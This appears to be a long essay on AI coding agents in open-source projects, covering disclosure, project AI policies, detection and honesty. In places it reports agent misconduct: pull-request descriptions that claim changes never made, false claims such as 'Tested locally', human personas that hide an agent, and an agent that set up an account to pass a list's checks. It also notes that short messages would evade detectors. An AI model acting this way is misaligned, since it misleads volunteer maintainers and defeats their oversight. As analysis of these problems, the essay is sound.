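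### Disclosure rates in quantum and scientific Python projects

Outside such experiments, disclosure is rare. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched the pull requests and commits of 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects from January to September 2026.

| | Quantum projects | Other scientific Python projects |
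|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an AI disclosure (median project) | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Commits with an AI disclosure (median project) | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Projects whose template asks about AI | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

The median disclosure rate on pull requests is about ten times as high in the other scientific Python projects as in the quantum projects. Templates may be part of the reason, since those of all eight other projects include a question about AI. But three of the quantum projects' templates include one too, the groups differ in many other ways, and the rates vary more within each group than between them.

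One person who discloses often can also skew a project's disclosure rate. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosing commits in the project's history.

These figures are minimums, because a search for disclosures can't find undisclosed AI use. In a separate survey of the quantum software community, 715 of 917 respondents (78 percent) said they used AI for quantum tasks. Some of that use was for reading papers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 78 percent and half a percent. Even among the pull requests that maintainers marked as slop, only 13.9 percent disclosed AI use at the outset.

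When contributors don't disclose how they used AI, maintainers spend time finding out. After a 2026 hackathon that Li and colleagues helped organise, maintainers said they had to do this even when the work was otherwise acceptable.

Most of this evidence is about people who used AI in some way. The disclosure rate for agents acting alone is unknown, and it will be hard to measure as long as counts leave out the agents that don't disclose.

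### "The set of contributors who did not need constraining"

Andrew Nesbitt made the hardest objection to disclosure rules in a parody of an Internet-Draft, the format in which engineers propose technical standards (Nesbitt, 2026). Under its requirements, "artificial contributors" must disclose their involvement, must not claim to be human and must not apologise more than twice in one review. Operators must not tell an agent that, for the purposes of this repository, it is a human.

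Under "Security Considerations", Nesbitt points out that every requirement depends on the operator choosing to disclose. Operators who choose to would mostly have behaved well anyway, and no document can make the others comply, so the standard "constrains precisely the set of contributors who did not need constraining".

This is true of operators who have decided to deceive, but Nesbitt's two groups leave out operators who have never thought about disclosure, and there seem to be a lot of those. Punkpeye's 21 emoji are hard to explain otherwise. The agents' operators had neither arranged disclosure nor forbidden it, so the agents followed the first instruction they found. Rules can also change what ordinary contributors do. Hora and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich in which adopting an AI policy brought more disclosure.

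For careless operators, the tool maker's default matters more than the project's rules. Zarzycki looked at repositories that had agent instructions and at least one of their latest 100 commits marked as AI work. In 88 percent of them, at least one mark came from Claude. Some tools add a trailer by default and others don't, so the figure reflects defaults as well as popularity. Horikawa and colleagues had to leave Codex out of their study because their detection rules could not identify its commits.

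Disclosure by default also covers people who would rather not disclose but don't check their submissions. In *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), Bitcoin Core developers discussed an instruction that would make agents add disclosure tags, and someone objected that contributors might disclose by accident. The developer maflcko replied that anyone who fails to read their own submission has only themselves to blame. A determined operator can still delete the trailer, and someone running OpenClaw can rewrite any of its defaults because its code is open.

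GitHub's label on a bot account is harder to remove, because it doesn't depend on anything the agent writes. It works for agents like Copilot that have their own accounts. When an agent uses a developer's login, though, GitHub has no simple way to tell its commits from the developer's. The AutoGPT project requires a signed contributor agreement, which involves logging in through a browser, and closes the pull request if nobody signs within a week. A signature shows that a person was probably there, but not who wrote the code. It may not be good evidence of a person for long, since punkpeye knows of at least one agent that signed up for an account on Glama and configured a software build there to pass the list's checks.

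Sanctions are aimed at those who deceive deliberately. The Deno project, which develops a tool for running JavaScript, says it does not penalise the use of AI but rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to disclose, provided that the project can recognise undisclosed use. Godot's automatic ban gives an agent's operator a reason to hide the agent, since a disclosed agent is certain to be banned and an undisclosed one is banned only if somebody notices.

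A ban is also a light punishment for an account like Kai Gritun's, which took almost no effort to create. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, try to make bans more severe by publishing a list of bad contributors that other projects can use. Concealment still can't be punished unless somebody discovers it.

### Detecting an agent that doesn't disclose

According to Nesbitt's appendix on detection, no reliable method exists. The informal signs include perfect formatting, four-paragraph commit messages and unusual politeness, but human contributors have reportedly begun to show all of them.

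The research mostly supports this. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the trailers and other signatures, and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. Given one random commit from an agent and one from a person, the best program scored the agent's commit higher about 86% of the time.

That result is less useful in a real project, where most commits come from people. Agents made 5.9 percent of the commits in the test, or 590 in every 10,000. At the threshold the researchers chose, the program would flag about 880 commits, roughly 290 from agents and 590 from people, and miss the other 300 agent commits. Some of the flagged commits counted as human may have come from agents, because the study treated any commit without a recognised signature as human. Even so, a flag is not enough evidence to accuse a volunteer.

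Agents are easier to identify from their pull request descriptions. *AgenTag* reports a score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, for distinguishing agents' pull requests from people's by title and description alone, and 0.81 in a stricter test on unfamiliar repositories. Both tests used equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people. If only one pull request in six came from an agent, and a detector classified 85 percent of each group correctly, just over half of the pull requests it flagged would be from agents.

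In both studies, the evidence came mainly from how agents write, and their code added little. A typical Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person's in the same project. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the best program's success rate with Claude Code fell from 86 pairs in 100 to 60, and guessing would get 50. An operator could probably remove much of the evidence by telling the agent to keep its messages short. Undisclosed mechanical output, the plainest of the four ways to send the charting fix, may therefore be the hardest to detect.

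People have no better way to settle a dispute over whether AI wrote a pull request. The maintainer of open-tv, a media player, closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, judging it probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only to complete lines of code as they typed. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but Horikawa and colleagues point out that the available evidence can't show who was right.

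When a pull request to Vitest, a testing tool, seems to come entirely from an automated agent, maintainers label it "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. This is a sensible way to act on a suspicion they can't prove, because a contributor they suspect wrongly only has to write one reply.

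## What do projects, laws and AI developers require?

Vitest's three-day rule comes from one of the 281 AI policies that Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found a policy in 245 of them, about one in eight. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search relied on file names and keywords and could have missed rules with unusual wording. The other 36 policies, which they added separately, come from well-known projects and organisations such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation.

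Most of the rules are very new. In a wider search of 10,000 repositories, Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Maintainers had created 84 of these in 2026 and already revised about half of the 92, so a contributor who read a project's policy in spring could be breaking it by autumn. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a directory by the analyst firm RedMonk, grew from 32 organisations to 86 by June 2026, though partly because readers reported policies it had missed.

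### Rules about code and rules about words

Projects are much more willing to accept AI-written code than AI-written conversation. Hora and colleagues' classification gives these counts:

| Number of policies, out of 281 | Permit or encourage AI | Forbid AI | Give no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 234 | 42 | 5 |
| Comments, discussions and other communication | 41 | 78 | 162 |
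| Issues, bug reports and security reports | 47 | 41 | 193 |

Only 15 policies ban AI from every kind of contribution. Of the 78 that forbid it in communication, at least 31 must accept AI-written code, because only 42 policies in total ban AI code and another five don't mention code. Under those policies, an agent could write the charting fix but not answer a question about it.

An earlier count by Hora and Robbes found that 26 of 118 policies (22 percent) discouraged AI, while 15 percent of those in the later survey forbid AI code. Hora and colleagues see no sign in these figures that projects are becoming more restrictive. They may be right, but the two surveys can't be compared fairly, because the earlier one also counted projects that discourage AI without forbidding it, and the later one includes less popular projects.

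*To Ban or not to Ban?* sorts 67 projects by their reasoning. Forty accept AI work under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing. Another 14 regard at least some of it as a risk that ordinary review can't remove, often because of doubts about copyright. The remaining 13 apply the same quality standards to everyone and don't much mind which tools a contributor used.

### When a project requires disclosure

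Of the 281 policies, 137 (49 percent) require contributors to disclose AI use, 13 explicitly make disclosure optional, and 131 don't cover it. Even if all 137 belonged to the 2,000 popular repositories, fewer than 7 percent of those repositories would require disclosure, so on most projects an agent that doesn't disclose what it is breaks no written rule.

Most of these rules put the disclosure in the pull request description, but the details differ a lot. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires the tool's name and the extent of its use in both the description and the commit messages. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a short note if AI wrote a "significant portion" of the work.

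Several projects have tried to define how much AI help is enough to matter. Graphite's *AI contribution policy* exempts single lines that an AI tool completes as the contributor types. Linebender, a group of Rust projects, uses the rule of thumb that an automatic completion needs disclosure once it contains several semicolons. Godot presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. These are reasonable ways to exempt minor help, but none is relevant to an agent that wrote the whole change.

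No single default form of disclosure can satisfy every project. RustPython tells contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer, while Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, forbids AI trailers and asks for the disclosure in the pull request description. The Kubernetes example comes from the guide to AI tools by Scientific Python, a community of research software projects. An agent therefore has to check each project's policy before it sends anything.

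The reasons for requiring disclosure are mostly practical. Spec Kit, a GitHub project, requires disclosure so that reviewers can decide how much scrutiny to apply. The Scientific Python guide says that a reviewer who knows which model wrote a change can check it with a model from a different family, which may not make the same mistakes. ESLint's *AI policy* allows maintainers to close undisclosed AI work without reviewing it.

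Projects that don't require disclosure may still be open to it. ClickHouse, a database project, compares AI to a keyboard and invites contributors to describe their methods if they want to. The project behind Goose, an AI agent, tells contributors it would be odd if they hadn't used AI. Maintainers who assume that every change involved AI learn little from a disclosure label, though they might still want to know whether a person has read the change.

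### An agent that nobody supervises

Most of these policies would bar Dana Reyes's unattended agent even if it fully disclosed what it was. Hora and colleagues found that 189 of the 281 policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the code. Twenty-six explicitly prohibit autonomous agents, and only three clearly permit full automation.

The Scientific Python guide offers sample policies at three levels of strictness, and even the least strict tells contributors not to open pull requests with fully autonomous agents. The guide distinguishes a developer who drives a tool and takes responsibility for the result from cheap models that run unattended and mass-produce pull requests. Dana's agent, which runs unattended but sends one tested fix, fits neither description well, but a maintainer short of time has little reason to make an exception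 for it.

Some maintainers address agents directly. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tell fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. The developers of DSPy, a toolkit for building programs on language models, more usefully instruct any agent that reads their policy to tell its user to submit the contribution themselves. This puts a person back in charge of the contribution, but it helps the maintainers only if that person reads it before submitting it.

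A few projects have stopped taking outside pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every external pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Its maintainers would rather have their own agents write the code. Lars Grammel, an engineer at the software company Vercel, explains that a team can come to trust an agent with a particular prompt after seeing it fix many bugs of the same kind. A label on a stranger's agent can't give maintainers that trust, because they don't know its prompt or its record.

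### "In your own words"

typescript-eslint's *AI Contribution Policy* is a good example of separate rules for code and words. The project makes a tool that checks code for mistakes, and its maintainers write that they "cannot and will not attempt to ban" contributions that use AI. They do ask contributors to keep AI-generated text out of issues, comments and pull request descriptions. They have found that AI descriptions mostly restate the changed lines, which a reviewer is about to read anyway. They want a short summary that draws on the contributor's own understanding.

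For the charting fix, an agent might write that `read_rows()` now returns an empty list when a file has no rows. Dana might write that her finance team exports an empty sheet at the end of every month and the program crashes each time. The maintainer could learn the agent's point from the code, but not Dana's. An agent that knew about the finance team could include that too, so part of typescript-eslint's complaint is about content. The rest is about the contributor's understanding, since writing the summary makes them work out what the change does.

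Ghostty applies its strictest rule about AI-written text to newcomers. Before sending a first pull request, a contributor must open a discussion that explains what they want to change and why. The instructions include "Write in your own voice, don't have an AI write this". If no maintainer vouches for the contributor, Ghostty automatically closes any pull request they open. The project's general AI policy is milder and allows AI help with issues and discussions if a person has reviewed and edited the text. The stricter rule makes sense for newcomers because their discussion post is often all a maintainer knows about them, but they can easily break the rule without being caught.

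Other projects have similar rules. According to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, llama.cpp banned AI-generated pull request descriptions in January 2026 and extended the ban to issues and discussions a month later. Palaeoverse's *AI policy* accepts AI-generated code that the contributor has reviewed, but requires a person to open the pull request and talk to the maintainers. Contributors may include material from a conversation with an AI if they put it in a quotation block.

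web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* has a similar compromise for a shared collection of tests for web browsers. Contributors must keep AI-generated material out of the main text of a description or reply, but can put it in a labelled section that stays folded until a reader opens it. The maintainer gets a short message from a person and can decide whether the rest is worth reading.

Linebender's developers explain the aim by saying that you shouldn't ask someone to read text that takes longer to read than it took to create. Nearly everything an agent writes fails that test, including a single accurate sentence.

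These rules concern who wrote the words, so an agent can't comply with them by changing its style. When an agent writes "Tests: 214 passed", that is AI-generated text just as a friendly apology would be.

### Writing in a second language, or with a disability

Zig bans AI help that many other projects accept. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits language-model output in code and prose, including paraphrased output. Contributors may not use a language model to translate or proofread their messages, even just to correct spelling, or to brainstorm or find bugs. The wording that Willison (2026) quoted in April already barred AI translation but did not name the other uses. Another rule is "No talking about use of chatbot/LLM services", so on a literal reading, a contributor who disclosed AI use there would break a second rule.

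As Cro explained with the poker comparison, Zig's maintainers invest in contributors more than in individual changes, so they want to see what the person actually wrote. Contributors can post in their own language rather than English, and readers can use whatever translation tool they like. De Deyne (2026), in *information overload*, doubts that an anti-AI policy makes sense for most projects, but considers it an interesting fit for a programming language, where changes need deep knowledge.

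Posting the original alongside an AI translation helps maintainers catch translation errors. Suppose a developer in Lisbon reports in Portuguese that the charting program sometimes fails on empty files, and an AI translates this as "always crashes". A maintainer who can't reproduce the crash can check the Portuguese if the developer included it. Otherwise, the mistake looks like the developer's own.

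It also makes every reader do the translating. In *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant preferred a message translated with a language model to one they couldn't read. A newcomer may reasonably fear that busy volunteers will skip a report in Portuguese, even if the rules allow it.

A rule that people must write in their own words is hardest on those who find writing the difficult part of contributing. Posting in another language doesn't help a dyslexic contributor who relies on a model to correct their writing. An ordinary spellchecker would presumably still be allowed, since it isn't a language model, but it catches fewer mistakes. Someone who finds typing painful might dictate rough notes and have a model turn them into paragraphs.

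Several projects allow contributors to use AI for help with language. Ibis' *Automated Code and AI* tells contributors not to let language models speak for them "except for translation or grammar edits". Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* lists help with writing comments, "especially in a non-native language", as an acceptable use.

The Scientific Python guide gives the fullest answer. It tells contributors to write their own descriptions because generated ones tend to be "verbose, impersonal, and a chore to read". It also reminds maintainers that people may use AI to overcome a language barrier or accommodate a disability, and advises them to treat contributors who are willing to engage as people, even when an AI is visibly working on their behalf. All three of its sample policies accept AI help with translation and grammar.

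Under the guide, contributors may use other AI-written prose but should mark it clearly, for example with a line at the top. They can write a message of their own above that line. If an AI is answering a reviewer on somebody's behalf, the reviewer should know.

| | AI-written code | AI-written descriptions | AI translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| typescript-eslint | Accepted if the contributor understands it | Contributors should avoid them | Not addressed |
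| Ibis | Accepted if the contributor has reviewed it | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Linebender | Accepted with disclosure, but not for a whole pull request | Not accepted | Accepted with disclosure |
| Scientific Python's most welcoming sample | Accepted with disclosure | Accepted if marked | Accepted |
| Zig | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |

The guide's approach works well for the developer in Lisbon, who supplies the content and needs help only with the English. It's less clear how it applies to the person who dictates notes, because turning notes into paragraphs is more than grammar help. That person would probably have to mark the result as AI text, and some reviewers would then be less inclined to teach them. Adding a sentence such as "I dictated this and an AI tidied it up" could avoid some of this, but contributors shouldn't have to explain a disability to get a bug fixed.

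None of these exceptions covers an agent acting alone. They let people use a tool to express what they mean in better English, but Dana's agent has no message from Dana to translate.

### Removing the label and owning the code

The maintainers of requests, a Python library for fetching data from the web, accept AI-assisted work but don't want an AI credited for it. Hora and colleagues quote the project's rule that contributors "must remove any LLM co-author tags and take full ownership of every line". The same sentence appears in the *Generative AI / LLM Policy* of attrs, another Python library. According to *Proposal*, a forum thread about adopting similar rules for the web framework Django, a maintainer named Hynek wrote the attrs policy after someone sent a pull request listing Claude as a co-author.

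The attrs policy is based partly on the uncertain copyright status of AI-generated work. Contributors to attrs keep the copyright in their code, so the project depends on their having it. The maintainers also want a person who understands the change and can defend it.

Paulo, who started the Django thread, objected to co-author credit for much the same reasons as sedited did at Bitcoin Core. Paulo also pointed out that Django has never listed code formatters as co-authors, even when one produced every line of a change.

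The rule still allows contributors to disclose AI use in the description, for example by writing "I used Claude for the tests." But it doesn't require this, so someone who follows it exactly may leave no sign that AI was involved. Another participant in the Django thread found the co-author line a bit heavy, but considered the information useful and wanted to keep it in the project's history.

Ownership determines who must explain and fix the code. Disclosure lets a reviewer know how the code was written and what kinds of mistakes to look for. A contributor can do one without the other. A developer who reads every line Claude wrote, then submits the code without mentioning Claude, has taken ownership but not disclosed Claude's role. The SourceHut agent lechynte did the reverse when it said it was software but named no operator.

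The legal reason for removing the tag is weaker than the human one, because deleting it doesn't change who wrote the code. According to one participant in the Django thread, the US Copyright Office's position is that copyright protects what people write but not purely AI-generated material. If that applies to a contribution, the contributor's promise that they own the copyright is mistaken with or without the tag. Without the tag, the project also loses a record that would have helped it find the affected lines. The promise still has some value because the project can hold a named person to it. Some projects have another motive, according to the Scientific Python guide. They would rather not know about AI use, so that nobody can single them out for it later.

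If an agent removes its disclosure when no person has taken responsibility for the text, it follows only half of this rule, which is worse than ignoring it. Suppose Dana's agent reads the instruction, removes its own trailer and submits the fix from her account, though nobody has taken ownership of the code. The trailer was accurate, and without it the maintainers will reasonably assume that Dana has read the code and stands behind it. The attrs policy bans unsupervised agents and treats a submission as a promise that the contributor understands the code, so Dana would have to read and understand the change before submitting it, or not submit it.

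### Two laws about telling people they are dealing with a machine

A project can close Dana's pull request or ban her account, but it can't fine anyone. The law that comes closest to requiring disclosure here is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and brings it to market or into use under their own name. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

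The law makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances that they are dealing with an AI. Dana doesn't need a notice when she types a request into Claude Code. A maintainer probably doesn't need one beyond the name and label on Copilot's bot account. But a maintainer who gets a fluent reply from Dana's own account has no obvious sign that an agent wrote it.

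The Act doesn't mention pull requests, and whether it covers them probably depends on what the agent does. If the agent only drafts a description for Dana to post, Dana is the one interacting with the maintainer. An agent that answers review comments by itself looks much more like a system that interacts directly with people. Its provider could argue that the agent was meant to interact only with the developers who run it, but that would be hard to defend if the product's documentation describes how the agent replies to reviewers.

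If Article 50 does apply, the disclosure in the pull request description might not satisfy its timing rule for the colleague who read the agent's third reply by email, because that email was the colleague's first interaction with the agent.

Dana usually wouldn't break this part of the Act by leaving out a label, because she isn't the provider. Someone who builds their own agent on OpenClaw might be a provider. The Act largely exempts open-source AI systems, but not those that fall under Article 50.

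California's 2018 bot law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user intends to deceive that person about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A free fix for a charting program does neither, though an agent that hid its identity to sell a maintainer a paid service would come closer to violating the law. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so an agent that shares Dana's account with her may not count.

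### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their models

AI developers also set rules for the models that agents run on. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic states that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely and directly asks. Businesses that build on Claude can give it a different name and personality and have it decline to say which model they use, but they cannot have it deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human.

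The constitution doesn't require Claude to announce itself in every message. An instruction to leave out any mention of AI, such as the one in Claude Code's undercover mode, can therefore be compatible with the rule until a maintainer asks whether Claude is an AI. Claude can then decline to discuss some details, but it shouldn't claim to be a person.

A persona such as Maria K. is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution. The name alone would be acceptable, but Anthropic counts creating a false impression as deception, even when every statement used to create it is true. The portrait and the habit of answering after lunch are meant to suggest that Maria K. is human. However, they belong to the account, and the model may never see them.

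Some of these protections refer specifically to users, and a maintainer isn't the user of Dana's agent. The agent should consider a review comment as information but doesn't have to obey it. But the constitution's general honesty standard covers everyone Claude interacts with, so a maintainer who asks should still get a true answer.

OpenAI gives developers more freedom to use a human persona. Under the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the default is that a model should not mislead the user. But a developer can assign the model a human persona and instruct it not to acknowledge that it is an AI. Other rules in the Model Spec still apply, including those against manipulating users. The honesty rule also mainly concerns the user, so a maintainer who receives an agent's pull request can rely on it less.

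These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may not always behave that way. Asking directly is still worthwhile for a maintainer, because a Claude-based agent that has said nothing about itself should then say that it is an AI. But an agent running on an OpenAI model might have instructions to keep up its persona, and other developers may have no rule on the subject. The question also has to reach the model in a form it can answer. In Sabău's experiment, Copilot received maintainers' questions only as instructions for revising code.

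## If an agent has disclosed itself, is a human voice still misleading?

Dana Reyes's agent opens its reply with "I'm an AI agent working for Dana Reyes", and then writes, "Sorry about the first version! I think this one handles empty files." A maintainer who has read the first sentence knows that an AI is writing, so it's not obvious that the human voice in the rest can mislead them.

One argument is that a human voice can't mislead once the agent has disclosed itself. To mislead people is to give them a false belief, and the usual worry is that readers will believe a person is writing. This maintainer knows that an AI is writing, and an apology won't change that, just as a first-person novel doesn't convince readers that its narrator exists. Ordinary sentences are also easier to read than fragments. "The program crashed because it expected at least one row" explains more than "Cause: zero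 rows".

This is a good argument about false beliefs about who wrote the message, but it assumes the reader saw the label and doesn't address other false beliefs.

The colleague who read the agent's third reply by email, for example, hadn't seen the label. "Good point" probably misled the colleague further by suggesting that Dana was listening, but a curt "Moved warning to status bar" from her account would also have looked like her own words.

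### Sentences that stay false

Some sentences are false even if the agent has disclosed what it is. Suppose the agent learned of the charting bug from an issue and answered the maintainer's comment after four minutes.

| Phrase | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I added a test for empty files." | True | The test is in the change. |
| "The first version missed this." | True | Anyone can check the first version. |
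| "I hit this bug at work." | False | The agent got the bug from somebody else's report. |
| "I've been thinking about this overnight." | False | The agent ran for four minutes. |
| "Tested locally", when no test ran | False | There is no result behind it. |
| "I think this one handles empty files." | Unclear | It could reflect a test result or just soften the sentence. |
| "Sorry about that!" | Unclear | It could be a formula or a report of regret. |
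| "I'll remember that for next time." | Unclear | It depends on whether the software saves the comment for later runs. |

A maintainer who knows that an agent is writing will probably ignore "overnight". "I hit this bug at work" is harder to ignore because, given the label, the maintainer could reasonably take it to mean that the agent ran into the crash while doing a job for Dana. That is also false, and it could lead the maintainer to give the fix a higher priority. "Tested locally" is the most dangerous of the three because people expect agents to run tests, so the label doesn't make the claim any less believable.

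Agents that readers can identify still make false claims about their work. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, researchers classified 432 descriptions that didn't fully match the code, and 45.4 percent claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Copilot and Devin both post from bot accounts, but 8.7 percent of Copilot's pull requests had a serious mismatch, compared with 0.4 percent of Devin's. These rates are rough because the researchers flagged mismatches with a scoring formula. In a sample they checked by hand, about a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed nearly half of the real cases. Still, a twentyfold difference between two agents with equally visible labels suggests that accuracy depends on something other than disclosure.

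### True sentences that mislead

Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. In one of its examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has tried to mislead John, but she hasn't lied under the traditional definition.

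It's doubtful whether an agent can lie in this sense, because the definition requires a belief and an intention. But an operator can lie through an agent by telling it to falsely claim "I hit this bug at work." If the agent writes that sentence without being told to, perhaps nobody has lied, but the maintainer still ends up with a false belief.

Some philosophers would call Mary's answer a lie. Barber (2019) argues in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* that the debate has focused too much on the contrast between lying and misleading, and has overlooked dishonest speech as a moral category of its own. A maintainer has even less reason to care which label applies, because an agent's message can cause trouble without containing any false statements.

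If the agent answers the colleague's three paragraphs about menus with "Thanks, that's really useful background," the reply implies that the writer has learned something and may use it on the next menu bug. "Sorry, I should have checked" implies that the writer will check next time. The label doesn't cancel these implications, because some agents keep a memory between tasks and the reader can't tell whether this one does.

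Promises are a further problem because it is hard to penalize an agent for breaking one. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, the philosopher Dennett (2019) describes asking students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract for itself, not on behalf of an owner. He thought robots were too invulnerable "to make a credible promise", since neither confinement nor dismantling would be much of a penalty for a machine with a backup. A maintainer can ban an agent's account for breaking its word, but that isn't much of a penalty either. "Dana will fix any problems this causes" is a better promise, if Dana has agreed to it, because the maintainer can hold her to it.

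### Whether an apology predicts anything

Even if nobody can punish an agent for breaking its word, its apology could still help predict what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The researchers told a model how the previous round had gone and let it send an apology of up to 30 words before it chose its next move. Their main experiment recorded 8,160 such games, with four models each playing against a copy of itself.

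Three models usually cooperated after apologising. When they apologised after a round in which they alone had defected, GPT-5.5 cooperated about 96 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 99 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73 percent of the games where it apologised and 41 percent of those where it didn't.

Mistral Large 3, by contrast, cooperated less often after mutual defection if it had apologised (49 percent of the time) than if it hadn't (94 percent). In one set of 30 games, both copies apologised and then both defected every time.

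The experiment shows that similar words can precede very different behaviour, depending on the model. Maintainers who read "sorry" often don't know which model wrote it, and few would know that model's record if they did. But the experiment involved no people and no code, and because the models chose when to apologise, the apologies may not have caused any of the differences. A more relevant experiment would check whether an agent that apologises for skipping the tests runs them before its next commit.

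### "Just what etiquette demands"

People also write courtesies they don't mean. A maintainer typing "Thanks for the patch!" for the fortieth time this month may feel no gratitude, and nobody would accuse them of deceit. It seems unfair to hold an agent to a stricter standard.

This reply has some support in the philosophical literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a servant, Igor, who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". Igor isn't lying if he means only that the visit is inconvenient and expects the visitor to understand that. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin writes that such a speaker "says just what etiquette demands". Greetings and exclamations are even easier to defend, because they aren't statements and so can't be false.

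Igor's defence depends on the visitor knowing the convention. Developers know that "thanks for the catch" acknowledges a correction, so an agent can use it without misleading them. No such convention covers "I was mortified when I saw the failing build" or "I'll remember that for next time". A maintainer may take the second literally and explain the next point at greater length.

The other defence of courtesy is that text without it can seem rude. Researchers have tested a similar claim about how readers react.

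### Readers who know and respond anyway

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this idea, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", as a useful starting point for research on politeness. If the idea is right, a maintainer could believe the label saying that an agent opened the pull request and still respond to the agent's apology as they would to a person's.

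Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They told 2,400 people in six countries that they would be chatting with an AI, then had them talk to GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, uneven reply times, casual language and a warm manner. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and gave prompt, neutral, factual replies.

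Participants rated the humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it (d = 0.25, a small effect). But they didn't trust it more. In a game where they could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points, the two groups gave almost identical amounts (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small effect. However, Brazilian participants reported more trust in the humanlike version, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked human without being warm. The researchers treat these country results as exploratory because they had only about 100 people per version in each country.

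*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's warmth affected people's trust in it, even though they knew it was a chatbot. The 115 participants were mostly young adults in Los Angeles. Each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot about biology, history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it on seven-point scales. For about half of the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence between three levels.

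| Change from lowest to highest level | Humanlike rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |

Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust, 0.54 of the 0.60 points, came between the lowest level and the middle one, perhaps because the least warm chatbot struck people as cold. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues may have found no effect because their neutral version was already friendly enough. Participants in the smaller study also saw warm and cold versions in turn, which made the contrast easier to notice. On this evidence, a little courtesy may keep an agent from seeming rude, but being right matters far more. Google researchers worked on both studies, and Google has a commercial interest in how people react to chatbots.

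Neither experiment involved code review. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) does, but it is an interview study, and the AI reviewed code instead of submitting it. Twenty engineers discussed reviews of their own code, some by other engineers and some that they knew came from ChatGPT. They described the AI's reviews as less emotionally taxing. One engineer liked that "the emotion part is actually removed", and another said that a very neutral tone would build trust. But a third enjoyed reading in ChatGPT's review that part of the code was correct, even though they knew the praise came from an AI.

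Reviewing an agent's pull request is a different task from receiving feedback as an author, and none of these studies measured how long people spent replying or what they merged. Research on how people describe AI doesn't fill this gap. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) found that 954 people were no more likely overall to trust products with humanlike descriptions, but those descriptions were sales pitches for invented products, not text that an AI had written to anyone. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) notes that there are few controlled experiments even on such descriptions.

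People can also respond socially to an agent without believing anything false about it. A maintainer who softens a reply because the agent wrote "sorry" may know that it's software, in which case nobody has deceived them. A company that sells a chatbot would welcome the extra writing that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found, but it would take up the time of an unpaid volunteer with a long queue of pull requests. That is a reason to limit the small talk even where it misleads nobody.

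### Red flags and counterfeit people

Two well-known proposals for making AI identify itself might seem to rule out a human voice. The first is a law proposed in *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015). It would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The name refers to an 1865 British law that required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag, and to Alan Turing, whose test rewards a machine for passing as human.

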